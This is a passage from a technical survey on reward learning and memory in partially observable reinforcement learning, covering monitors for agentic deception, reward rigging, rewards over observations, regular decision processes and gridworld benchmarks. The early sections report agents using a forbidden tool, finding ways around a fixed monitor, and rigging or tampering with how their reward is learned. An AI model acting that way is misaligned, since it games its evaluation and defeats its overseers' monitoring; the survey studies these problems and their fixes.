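A different approach is to improve the evidence. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people to judge outcomes after experiencing them, because they are less uncertain about the past than about the future. This would help if the missing information emerges before they judge, as when a user later finds that CUDA doesn't work.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a second AI model that monitors the agent's full record. When the monitor flags possible deception, a third model checks the claim against the record, and the agent loses reward if the record supports the claim. The monitor keeps training alongside the agent.

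In one test, language models answered questions and had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The largest model trained used the tool almost every time when its reward depended only on the outcome. It used the tool 25% of the time with a fixed monitor and almost never with a monitor that learned. After training with the learning monitor, it answered 47% of questions correctly without the tool, compared with 33% before training. Under one kind of fixed monitor, violations fell at first and then rose as the agent found ways around the monitor.

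These results support checking the whole process instead of only its outcome. But the monitor could read everything the agent did, so the method gives the evaluator information it previously lacked. It does not solve the problem for events that nobody recorded.

### When the agent chooses the evidence

In the CUDA example, the learner can finish learning the reward before the agent starts training. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward and pursues it at the same time. The learning process gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$ after the complete history $h$. The agent then maximises the average of

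$$R^\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h),$$

where $\rho$ stands for the learning process.

This reward is history-dependent even if every candidate $R$ is Markovian, because the history is both the behaviour being scored and the evidence for how to score it. An agent can therefore increase its reward either by doing better on the likely candidates or by making an easier candidate more likely.

In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother. If asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1 under either function, the child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. But for either reward function taken alone, asking the father would give 1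 more.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the average reward function it expects to learn. Formally, from any point $h_m$ in the history,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent can still learn something from asking a question, but it cannot expect the answer to lean towards an easier reward.

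A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The environment $\mu$ must then fix the probability of each reward function, so that the history serves only as evidence about the environment:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The career example can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child knows about its parents. If the parents always agree and are equally likely to give either answer, the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

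If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be either career, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence it. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the reward depends on which of them the child asks, so the environment alone does not determine it.

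An unriggable process can still reward the wrong behaviour. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The reward functions for a White win and a Black win are still equally likely, so this is not rigging. But the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

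The paper proves that an unriggable process has the same expected rewards, and therefore the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. The equivalent process can be strange. In the example where the parents' answers are independent, it assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward when both parents would say "banker". So an uninfluenceable process does not necessarily give the reward people intended.

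### A gridworld with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues also turned the example into a 4 by 3 gridworld. Money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away in the other direction. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Before asking anyone, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each reward function.

They compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose reward is whatever it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, in this case going straight to the mother. The counterfactual agent can still ask the father, but his answer matters only as evidence of what the mother would have said. The same construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

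| What the agent knows about the answers | Ordinary agent, by its own learned reward | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same, banker or doctor equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows the mother's answer but walks to her anyway, because the reward changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it knows that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, but it avoids both because the money counts for half of 10 as long as it doesn't ask. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

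The researchers chose the mother's answer as the correct one and also built it into the default policy, so the counterfactual agent was bound to do well. In a real application, somebody would have to choose a suitable default and define what counts as asking. The paper also warns that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. This creates a trade-off, because people may want to modify the process when they discover a mistake.

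Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse related incentives to tamper with a reward function or its inputs, and describe designs that remove these incentives. Such designs are harder to apply if the evaluator's wishes can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a person's reward uninfluenceable if it would develop the same way whatever policy the agent followed, including doing nothing, so even good advice counts as influence if it changes what someone wants.

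### Does a reward over observations mean anything on its own?

A designer might try to avoid relying on human judgements by basing the reward on the agent's observations. Turner objects in *against rewards over observations* that many states of the world can produce the same camera image. Suppose the reward is the number of blue pixels in the image. The agent might look for blue objects, or it might show itself a blue screen forever. We can't tell which from the reward function alone, because that depends on what the environment lets the agent do.

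In the Cookie domain, for example, suppose the designer wants no uneaten cookies and gives the agent 1 point for every step on which it sees none. An agent that presses the button and then waits in the hallway earns the maximum reward while a cookie sits in one of the rooms. If the button were broken, the same reward would do no harm.

According to Turner, the argument still applies to rewards based on the last few observations, but rich observations probably weaken it. It does not apply when the agent sees the full state, at least in finite, deterministic environments. Turner also exempts methods in which people grade whole sequences of observations. That exemption is only partial, since the evaluator in the CUDA example reads the whole log and still misjudges the result.

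Turner has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed, arguing that rewards do not specify an agent's goals and are more like a learning rate for each piece of data. This argument is a reason to doubt that a trained agent will seek out blue screens, but it does not affect the narrower claim that the optimal policy for such a reward depends on the environment.

The best reply is to reward what the agent can infer from its history. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a donor in Dominica who pays to prevent malaria in Africa and may never see the result. An agent can have such a goal if its reward at each step is the expected value of the true reward, given everything it has perceived. In the Cookie domain, the designer could give the point only when the four-state machine is in $u_0$, the state for "no cookie". Waiting in the hallway after a button press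 would then earn nothing. Turner's main point still holds, because the machine works only if its rules match how the environment behaves.

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, compared rewarding observations with rewarding learned hidden states. Their agent explored a short hallway at random, learned a model with hidden states, and then had to reach the middle. In one version, the middle produced distinctive observations. Rewarding those observations worked well, and rewarding the learned state did worse when data were scarce.

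In the other version, the agent received the same mixture of observations in the middle as when it had no information about its location. When rewards depended on observations, staying in the middle therefore offered no advantage, and the planner made unnecessary resets. The planner behaved correctly with a reward on the learned state, once the model was accurate enough.

The learner cannot always identify the hidden states. Shaw and colleagues construct two three-state environments that produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does, although their states change in different ways. Two of the states look alike. The learner can reward both, but if the designer wants to reward only one, the learner needs to know which environment it is in, and it cannot discover this from any amount of experience.

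## When can recorded data tell a correct model of history from a wrong one?

Shaw and colleagues' two three-state environments produce the same observations whatever the agent does. More often, an experiment could distinguish two models of an environment, but the agent that collected the data never performed it. A learner with only the recorded data may then settle on the wrong model, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

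### Regular decision processes

The most exact results concern a class of environments that Brafman and De Giacomo introduced in *Regular Decision Processes* (2019). In a regular decision process, both the observations and the rewards can depend on the whole history, but only through the state of a finite automaton. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the automaton moves from state $q$ to

$$q' = \delta(q, a, o).$$

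The probability of each observation depends only on the automaton's state and the action:

$$\Pr(o \mid h, a) = e(o \mid q, a).$$

If the rewards take finitely many values, we can count them as part of the observation. The agent sees its actions and observations but not $q$. If it knew $\delta$, it could calculate $q$ from its history and solve an ordinary MDP. A learner has to infer both $\delta$ and $e$ from data. The theory assumes that neither changes over time.

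A reward machine in a fully observed environment is the special case in which history affects only the rewards. A perfect reward machine also gives a regular decision process, because the current observation and machine state can together serve as $q$.

Regular decision processes lie between MDPs and POMDPs. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) describes them as the POMDPs in which the history determines the hidden state.

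Cipollone and colleagues fit the Cookie domain into the class, with the same four memory values as the four-state reward machine, although the domain seems to break this rule because nobody can infer from the history where the cookie has just landed. After the button press, the automaton is in the state "cookie in either room", and the first room the agent enters has a 50% chance of containing a cookie. In effect, the environment places the cookie at random when the agent looks. An agent that sees only its own room cannot distinguish this from random placement at the button press.

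The robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' four-square corridor cannot be modeled exactly as a regular decision process, because its belief can take infinitely many values. Brafman and De Giacomo note that regular decision processes can still approximate POMDPs. If episodes have at most $H$ steps, we can give every history its own automaton state, but this may take up to $2(|A||O|)^H$ states, or about two million with two actions, two observations and ten steps.

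### A policy that never separates two models

In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel give a small example called the T-maze. At each step, the agent waits or runs and then observes "left" or "right". The first observation is a cue. One model has three states (no cue yet, cue was left, cue was right) and predicts that running after the cue always shows the cue again. The other model has a single state and predicts that left and right are equally likely at every step. The three-state model makes the same prediction for the first step and for waiting.

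To compare the models, we compute each one's likelihood, $L(h)$, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the observations given the actions.

| History | Model with memory | Model without memory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see left, wait and see right | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1 |
| Wait and see left, run and see left | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 2 |
| Wait and see left, run and see right | 1/2 × 0 = 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 0 |

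By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models $M$ and $M'$ after history $h$ are

$$\frac{P(M \mid h)}{P(M' \mid h)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(M')} \times \frac{L_M(h)}{L_{M'}(h)}.$$

The behaviour policy's own probabilities do not appear, because they are the same under both models and cancel.

If the agent runs after seeing the cue and then sees the other direction, that observation refutes the model with memory. If it sees the cue again, the odds in favour of memory double, so ten such episodes turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. But if the agent always waits, every history of $n$ steps has likelihood $2^{-n}$ under both models. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds do not change even after a million steps. The learner cannot tell from the odds alone whether it is learning slowly or not at all.

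Murjani and Patel call two models equivalent under a behaviour policy if they give the same likelihood to every history the policy can produce. They prove in one line of algebra that data from the policy then never changes the odds between the two models, and they checked both this theorem and the T-maze example by computer. The always-waiting policy visits all three states of the model with memory, including each cue state in half of the episodes, so visiting every state is not enough to identify the model.

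This policy never runs, and an action that never occurs would cause the same trouble in an MDP. But the problem can also arise when a policy takes every action and misses only the informative combination of history and action. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The records contain many shipments and many late deliveries on that route, but no shipment just after a late one, so we cannot tell from them whether lateness persists, as the planner's rule assumes.

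The three-state and four-state machines for the Cookie domain are another such pair, if we attach the right probabilities to each state. After the agent finds the green room empty, the four-state machine assigns probability 1 to a cookie being in the blue room, while the three-state machine assigns 1/2. If the agent always searches the blue room first, its data cannot show which machine is right, even though it visits every room.

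The ambiguity is harmless here because both machines lead to the same optimal policy. It could matter if somebody moved the rooms so that searching the green room first saved time. Similarly, two rewards that explain the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour on a new map. When two models are equivalent under a policy, data collected with that policy cannot distinguish them, but they may still differ in what the agent should do.

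### Searching for the missing experiment

Murjani and Patel's test, PEC, decides whether two models are equivalent under a policy. It runs both automata side by side on the same actions and observations:

1. It starts from the pair of initial states.
2. At each pair it reaches, it compares the two models' predictions for every action the policy can take.
3. If any prediction differs, it stops and returns the pair and the action.
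4. Otherwise, it adds every pair that these actions and their possible observations can lead to.
5. If it runs out of new pairs, the models are equivalent under the policy, however long the episodes.

In the T-maze with the always-waiting policy, the search has only three pairs to check, and both models predict the same results from waiting in each. If the policy sometimes runs, the search reaches the pair "cue was left" and "no memory", where running gives "left" with probability 1 in one model and 1/2 in the other. The search checks pairs in order of distance from the start, so it finds the shortest experiment that would distinguish the two models.

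The test works because the likelihoods are products. The two products have the same factors until the first disagreement, where their factors differ. Comparing whole histories would be less convenient because two different routes through the automata can have the same likelihood by coincidence, as in $\frac12 \times \frac23 = \frac13 \times 1$, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

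With $|Q|$ and $|Q'|$ states in the two models, the search takes time proportional to at most

$$|Q| \times |Q'| \times |A| \times |O|.$$

Murjani and Patel compared PEC with a direct check of all histories up to a fixed length on 3,700 pairs of models, 2,500 drawn at random and 1,200 built to be equivalent. The two methods agreed on every pair. In a separate speed test, PEC took 4.65 seconds to certify an equivalent pair with about a million combinations of states.

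Knowing the missing experiment is most useful when random behaviour would rarely perform it. In a corridor where the agent must take eight particular actions in a row, a random agent gets the informative result in one of 256 episodes. A standard strategy from automata learning, which returns to a known state before acting at random, gets it in about 12% of episodes. The designed experiment gets it every time. But in the four small test environments, random exploration did as well as the designed experiments.

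Choosing one action at a time for its expected information can fail completely. In one environment, a row of slot machines, playing the second arm and then the third unlocks the best payoff. Neither action is informative alone, so the step-by-step method gave no reason to try the pair.

### What the test needs to be given

PEC compares two given models. If it finds them equivalent, the data cannot be used to tell them apart. If it finds a difference, enough data can provide evidence for one over the other, but both may be wrong, and a third model may fit just as well. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether one model in a large class can be identified from data.

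The models must also include predictions for actions that the data do not contain. If somebody estimates these predictions from simulations or other data, small errors make every pair of predictions look different. PEC then needs a tolerance $\tau$. Suppose no estimate is off by more than $\eta$ and real differences are at least $\gamma$. The verdict is correct if

$$2\eta < \tau < \gamma - 2\eta.$$

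With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, any tolerance between 0.2 and 0.3 works. If $\eta$ is 0.125 or more, no tolerance is safe.

The basic version also assumes that the set of actions the policy might take is the same after every history. This holds for all the policies in the experiments but not for the freight planner's. Because the planner sometimes uses the route, PEC would treat it as possible even right after a late delivery, and would wrongly report that the records can separate the models. To fix this, Murjani and Patel describe adding a third automaton that tracks the actions the policy allows. This multiplies the running time by the number of states in that automaton, and it works only if a finite automaton can represent the policy's rule.

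### What guarantees for learning assume

Abadi and Brafman (2020) gave the first method for learning these models in *Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes*. It groups histories that seem to have similar consequences, fits an automaton to the groups and plans with a tree search. Their experiments showed that it can work, but they did not prove that it finds the right automaton. A year later, *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* proved that an agent exploring at random can learn a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in several parameters of the process. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

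Cipollone and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for recorded data. Their algorithm, RegORL, uses half of the episodes to build the automaton, merging two histories when their recorded continuations look alike. It then replaces the observations in the other half with automaton states and applies an ordinary method for learning from recorded MDP data.

Recovering the whole automaton requires a behaviour policy that takes every action in every automaton state with nonzero probability. The policy must also make the states distinguishable, meaning that for any two states possible at the same step, some continuation is more probable after one than after the other by at least $\mu_0 > 0$.

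The always-waiting policy has $\mu_0 = 0$ in the T-maze because each continuation is as likely after one cue as after the other. RegORL would therefore merge the two cue states and lose the memory of which cue appeared. Murjani and Patel calculated $\mu_0$ exactly in four environments, and it was zero in three of them. In the fourth, the policy could reach only one state at each step, so the assumption held trivially. PEC classified the candidate models as equivalent in all four, and the experiments it identified made $\mu_0$ positive every time.

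The result shows that neither $\mu_0$ nor a count of visited states is a reliable warning, and that a learner could apply RegORL to useless data without detecting the problem. It does not show that the assumption usually fails in practice, because Murjani and Patel chose behaviour policies that never take one of the available actions. All four policies therefore also violate the requirement to try everything.

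### How much data is enough?

Cipollone and colleagues' original formula for the number of episodes needed to recover the automaton was, apart from logarithms, $\sqrt{H}/(d_{\min}\,\mu_0)$. Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes*, a team that includes all four authors of the original paper, reported a mistake in the proof. The corrected figure is

$$\frac{H}{d_{\min}\,\mu_0^2},$$

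where $H$ is the length of an episode and $d_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination of automaton state, action and observation that occurs at any step.

The number of automaton states appears directly only in the logarithms, but it also affects $d_{\min}$. If 100 states are possible at some step, at least one occurs in at most 1% of episodes. The amount of data needed therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of states possible at one step, and much faster if some states are hard to reach.

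A second version of the algorithm ignores states that the behaviour policy rarely visits, and the amount of data it needs is proportional to the total number of states. The behaviour policy only has to sometimes do whatever the best policy would do, rather than try everything. If the best policy takes a particular action in a particular state in every episode, and the behaviour policy does so in one episode out of 50, the algorithm needs 50 times as much data.

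The term $\mu_0$ can be a far bigger problem. Deb and colleagues use a longer T-maze, in which the first observation indicates whether the goal is above or below the far end of a corridor. At each of the $N$ squares along the way, the agent receives one of two equally likely observations. Each possible continuation includes a specific sequence of these $N$ observations, so its probability is at most about $2^{-N}$, and $\mu_0$ has the same upper bound. For $N = 20$, that bound is about one in a million, so $1/\mu_0^2$ is at least about a trillion.

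They avoid this by comparing the probabilities of simple patterns. For example, the chance that the agent will at some point go north and receive a reward is 1/2 if the goal is above and 0 if it is below, however long the corridor. The requirement still contains $1/\mu_0^2$, but $\mu_0$ is now the largest difference in probability for any pattern on a chosen list. A longer list increases the requirement only slightly, because the formula uses the logarithm of its length.

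With 100 recorded episodes, the pattern method learned automata whose size grew only linearly with the corridor's length, up to a length of 100. A version that compared single continuations became too slow once episodes were longer than about 15 steps. The pattern method also found an optimal policy in the Cookie domain, but its automaton had 91 states instead of four, partly because each state also has to record the time step and what the agent can see.

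The designer still has to choose the patterns, and the guarantee doesn't apply if none of them separates two states that matter. No list of patterns could distinguish the two cues in data from the always-waiting policy in Murjani and Patel's T-maze, because the continuations after the two cues have exactly the same distribution. States that even the best policy seldom reaches also still take a lot of data to learn.

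Cipollone and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows at least as fast as $H/\mu_0$. However, $\mu_0$ here adds up the differences over all continuations, so it can be much larger than the difference for any single one.

### When only the reward depends on history

The problem is much easier if the agent can see the environment's state, knows which state the reward machine is in, and can explore for itself. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) make these assumptions in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, QR-Max, receives the machine's current state at every step but does not need the machine's rules in advance.

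QR-Max builds on R-Max, a method that assumes that anything it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore seeks out what it does not know. Applied to the product process, R-Max has to try every action $m$ times in every pair of environment state and machine state, which takes

$$|S|\,|Q|\,|A|\,m$$

observations. QR-Max learns the environment and the machine separately, and needs

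$$|S|\,|A|\,m_E + |S|\,|Q|\,m_Q,$$

where $m_E$ and $m_Q$ are the numbers of trials for each part. If the machine is deterministic, $m_Q = 1$ is enough.

In an office with 108 cells, four actions and a machine with four states, R-Max needs 67,392 observations and QR-Max needs 17,280 when $m = m_E = 39$, the value Trapasso and colleagues use for $m_E$. With eight machine states, R-Max needs twice as many, 134,784, while QR-Max needs only 17,712. The bound on the number of steps before the agent acts well is larger than these counts, but it grows with the number of machine states in much the same way.

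In a 12 by 9 version of OfficeWorld, QR-Max needed about 24,000 steps on average to match the optimal policy, compared with 272,000 for R-Max. QRM, which knew the machine's rules, needed 225,000. A version of QR-Max that also knew the rules needed about 3,100.

The saving comes from applying what the agent learns about movement in one machine state to all the others. This would give wrong predictions in the Cookie domain, where the chance of finding a cookie in a room depends on the machine state. There the agent must learn the results of its actions separately for each machine state. If it is not told the machine state, it must first perform the experiments that reveal which histories differ.

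## What do the gridworld tests measure, and what have they shown?

Gridworld tests measure whether an agent earns more reward when it remembers the right things. In the main comparison between learned reward machines and deep learning, the reward-machine agents reached or approached the optimum in two small domains where networks with their own memory made little progress. This is good evidence about those domains and networks, but weaker evidence about reward machines in general, because people chose the events by hand and later work has found other reasons why agents with memory can do well or badly on such tests.

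### When does a test require memory?

When part of the state is hidden, an agent needs memory only if two histories can end in the same observation but require different actions. For example, the cookie agent can have the same observation in the hallway before and after pressing the button, but it should act differently in each case.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, turn this idea into a theorem. An agent faces one of two environments and does not know which. Suppose that every nearly optimal policy reaches a certain state, after at most $T$ steps, with probability at least $\rho$. Suppose also that the good actions there are different in the two environments, and that each is better than any other action by at least $\Delta$. If the agent's expected return is within

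$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,\gamma^T \Delta$$

of the best possible in both environments, the contents of its memory at that state must have different probabilities in the two environments.

For example, an agent reads a sign that points left or right, then reaches a junction four steps into the episode. The reward is 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong turn, so $\Delta = 2$. With $\rho = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold is 0.656. The best possible return is also 0.656, and an agent that turns at random gets 0 on average, so it falls short by exactly the theorem's threshold. If an agent falls short by no more than 0.1, its memories after the two signs must differ by at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

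The theorem does not apply if some action is good in both environments. For example, an agent doesn't need different memories for a sign that allows either turn and a sign that points left, because turning left is correct in both cases.

A second theorem shows that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict returns for a sufficiently varied set of goals, it also contains an approximate model of what happens after each action. This is one reason to want the four-state cookie machine even though three states are enough for the original goal.

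Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, propose checking whether agents do better when they receive more information about the state and everything else stays roughly equal. If so, they call the domain memory-improvable. In the game Battleship, for instance, an agent might see only whether its last shot hit, or a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, or the ships themselves. The first version sets a floor for performance, and an agent that learns to remember should be able to match the second but often can't match the third.

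We can apply the same check to the Cookie domain by counting room visits, as in the earlier sections:

| What the agent can use | Room visits per cookie | Cookies per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Only its current observation | 5.8 | 17 |
| Its place in a fixed route (orange, green, blue, repeat) | 3 | 33 |
| Everything it has seen | 2.5 | 40 |
| A view of all the rooms | 2 | 50 |

Memory can clearly improve performance in this domain. But an agent that follows the fixed route gets 33 cookies without ever working out where the cookie is, almost twice the 17 that an agent without memory gets. An agent that keeps track of the cookie gets 40. To show that an agent is doing this, a test has to distinguish 33 cookies from 40, which is much harder than distinguishing 17 from 40.

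### Three rooms and a hallway

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their method on the Cookie domain and two others with the same layout. In each, a hallway connects three rooms, the agent sees only the room it is in, and 5% of its actions fail. The hallway makes the tasks difficult because the agent sees the same thing there for many steps in a row, while the best action depends on what happened earlier.

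| Domain | Task | What the agent must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | Eat as many cookies as possible in 5,000 steps | Whether it has pressed the button, and which rooms it has searched since |
| Symbol | Read a sign in the orange room, then go to the matching symbol in the green or blue room | The symbol on the sign, and the direction of the arrow if there is one |
| 2-Keys | Open two doors to reach the coffee in the orange room | Where it has seen each key |

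In the Symbol domain, the green and blue rooms each contain the same three symbols. The sign shows one of these symbols, sometimes with an arrow. A club with an arrow to the right means that the club in the east room is correct, and a club alone means that either club is correct. The episode ends when the agent reaches any symbol, with a reward of 1 if the symbol is correct and −1 otherwise.

A guess is right at most a third of the time, so guessing earns −1/3 or less on average. An agent without memory does best by avoiding all the symbols, which earns 0. A learner can therefore beat a random policy here without remembering anything.

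There are nine possible signs (three symbols, each with a left arrow, a right arrow or no arrow). A machine that predicts every reward needs ten states, one for each sign and one for "not read yet". Toro Icarte and colleagues set the limit at exactly ten states in these experiments. Their search ignores rewards, but it can still favour a machine that records the sign, because as long as the sign stays up, remembering it helps to predict what the agent will see when it returns to the orange room.

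In 2-Keys, each door needs a different key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. The keys may both be in the green room, both in the blue room, or one in each. The agent has to make two trips, and before the second it must remember where it saw the other key.

The Symbol and 2-Keys domains seem to need more memory than the Cookie domain. In the earlier comparison of optimisers, with a million training steps, raising the limit from five to ten machine states improved the best average score by 9% in Symbol and 4% in 2-Keys, but by almost nothing in Cookie.

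### Reward machines against deep learning

Toro Icarte and colleagues trained two versions of their agent. Both collected traces over 200,000 random steps (40 episodes in the Cookie domain) and then learned a reward machine. One learned its policy with DDQN, a standard form of deep Q-learning, using the current observation and the machine state as input. The other used a deep version of the modified QRM described earlier.

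They compared these agents with four deep-learning baselines. One was DDQN with the last ten observations as input. The other three, A3C, ACER and PPO, adjust a policy directly, and each used an LSTM as its memory.

The reward-machine agents reached an optimal policy in the Cookie domain and came close to one in the Symbol domain. In 2-Keys, the QRM version ended with considerably better policies than the DDQN version. The baselines all did better than acting at random but made little progress in any of the three domains. The researchers plot learning curves next to the optimum but don't provide a table of final scores, so the exact sizes of the remaining gaps in Symbol and 2-Keys are not available.

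QRM also learned faster than DDQN, but it was less stable when the machine came from tabu search, the weaker of the two local search methods. QRM relies more on the machine's structure, so errors in that structure probably harm it more.

### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison favoured the baselines in two ways, the first being how runs were scored. The curves for the reward-machine agents show the median of 30 runs, while those for A3C, ACER and PPO show the best of at least 30 and those for DDQN the best of five. The researchers chose the best run separately for every 10,000 training steps, so a curve can combine the lucky periods of different runs. If each run had a 10% chance of doing well in a given period, the best of 30 would do well 96% of the time. The baselines still scored low, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

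The baselines also received the labelling function's output, which included the room's colour, whether the agent was carrying a key, and events such as a button press. They could therefore detect a cookie too, so this ability doesn't explain why the reward-machine agents won.

The ten-observation baseline probably had enough information in the Cookie domain as well. To search optimally, it only has to remember what happened on its last room visit. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the shortest path between any two rooms takes fewer than ten steps, so that visit should still be among the last ten observations, although failed moves and random exploration can push it out. In 2-Keys, the agent may also have last seen the second key more than ten steps before opening the first door.

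The tests also favoured the reward machines in other ways. Their memory can change only when a named event occurs, and the people who built the domains also chose the events. A recurrent network receives the same events among many other inputs and has to learn that most steps in the hallway don't matter. The comparison did not include a recurrent network that updates its memory only when the events change. Such a network would help show whether the advantage comes from the finite machine or from restricting when memory can change.

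The tuning was also limited. Each recurrent run drew a random learning rate and a random number of memory units between 64 and 512, along with one further setting for ACER and PPO. Everything else stayed at its default, including the number of steps over which training can connect an early observation with a later reward, which could matter a lot in a long hallway.

The domains are also tiny, with only a few events. Success in three rooms shows that the method can work when somebody supplies suitable events, but not how often such events are available.

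### Later agents on similar tasks

The baselines date from 2015 to 2017, and the experiments from 2019 to 2021. Researchers have since tested newer agents on related domains, but mostly without a reward-machine learner for comparison.

One version of the Cookie domain uses MiniGrid, a toolkit for building gridworlds. A central room has four hidden corridors, whose entrances move between episodes. One corridor contains the button, and the cookie appears at the end of one of the other three. Over five runs, PPO with a recurrent network learned only to search the corridors at random, as did an agent that learned a model by predicting its future observations and rewards. The two agents that did better had access to the full hidden state during training, but not afterwards. The better of these learned to estimate its belief about the hidden state and found a strong solution.

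A related task suggests why the recurrent agents struggled. A sphinx in one corner of a grid reveals which of three boxes contains the reward. When asking for the hint carried no penalty, all the agents learned to ask and then open the right box. When the penalty was 0.3, only the agent with the learned beliefs learned to do this. The recurrent networks could store a hint, but an agent that has not yet learned to use hints has no reason to give up reward for one. Pressing the cookie button poses a similar problem, because it takes time and earns nothing immediately. Agents may therefore fail some "memory tests" because they explore poorly.

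*Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* compared three methods that learn automata from recorded episodes. In an easier Cookie domain, with four rooms and a horizon of nine steps, all three allowed an optimal policy that earned 1.0 per episode, so this version can't show which method is better. In a T-maze with a corridor, like the one Deb and colleagues used, two methods earned 4.0 and the third earned 0.

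*Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests a transformer agent on tasks similar to the Symbol domain. A hallway has coloured beacons at one end and two flags of different colours at the other. The agent sees only a 2-by-3 patch of cells and must go to the flag that matches the beacons. A harder version has four rooms and a new layout in every episode, so the agent has to find the beacon and the flags before it can use what it remembers.

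Wu and colleagues also trained an agent on their 25 by 25 grid, using ordinary Q-learning with the two learned machines as memory. The agent reached an optimal policy. Learning the machines took about 70 minutes. They did not compare the agent with any deep-learning baselines.

The most direct recent comparison with a recurrent network is still the one by Parac and colleagues, though the earlier caveat about shaping rewards applies. The later results suggest that such tasks are hard for recurrent PPO, but they do not show how the strongest agents of 2026 would perform on the original three domains.

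### Memory or a clock?

Even a clear win for an agent with memory can have an unexpected cause. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, examined one such win in XLand-MiniGrid, another toolkit for gridworlds. The agent had 32 steps to pick up a red ball on a 7 by 7 grid that also contained a green key. It saw only a 5 by 5 area in front of it, and a success at step $t$ earned

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{32}.$$

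An agent with an LSTM succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without memory. This looks like a benefit of remembering where the agent has already searched. But the LSTM agent had about four times as many parameters, and it could also use its memory to count steps. Reveron-Fonseca trained further agents to separate these explanations and tested them on 64 new maps:

- A memoryless network as large as the LSTM, with the current time step as an extra input, came within 3.3 points of the LSTM.
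- Without the time step, the extra size made no measurable difference.
- A memoryless network a quarter of the LSTM's size came within about 5 points when it received the time step.
- So did an LSTM that received the time step but had its memory erased at every step.

A linear formula could also recover the time step from the trained LSTM's memory. Most of the apparent benefit of memory on this task therefore came from knowing the time. An agent that knows the time can change its behaviour as the deadline approaches, and may also be able to follow a timetable, such as turning for the first few steps and then walking.

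A timetable would help in the Cookie domain too, because the agent could use it to follow the fixed route in the table above. It would be harder to follow there, because about 250 of the 5,000 actions in an episode fail, and the agent would soon fall behind unless the timetable allowed for delays. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward-machine agents also reached the optimum, which an agent on a fixed route cannot do. A clock is therefore a much less plausible explanation for their result, although a baseline with a clock would have been useful.

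Reveron-Fonseca also worked out how many training runs such comparisons need. If two agents train with the same random seeds and the difference between them has variance $V$ from seed to seed, an experiment needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

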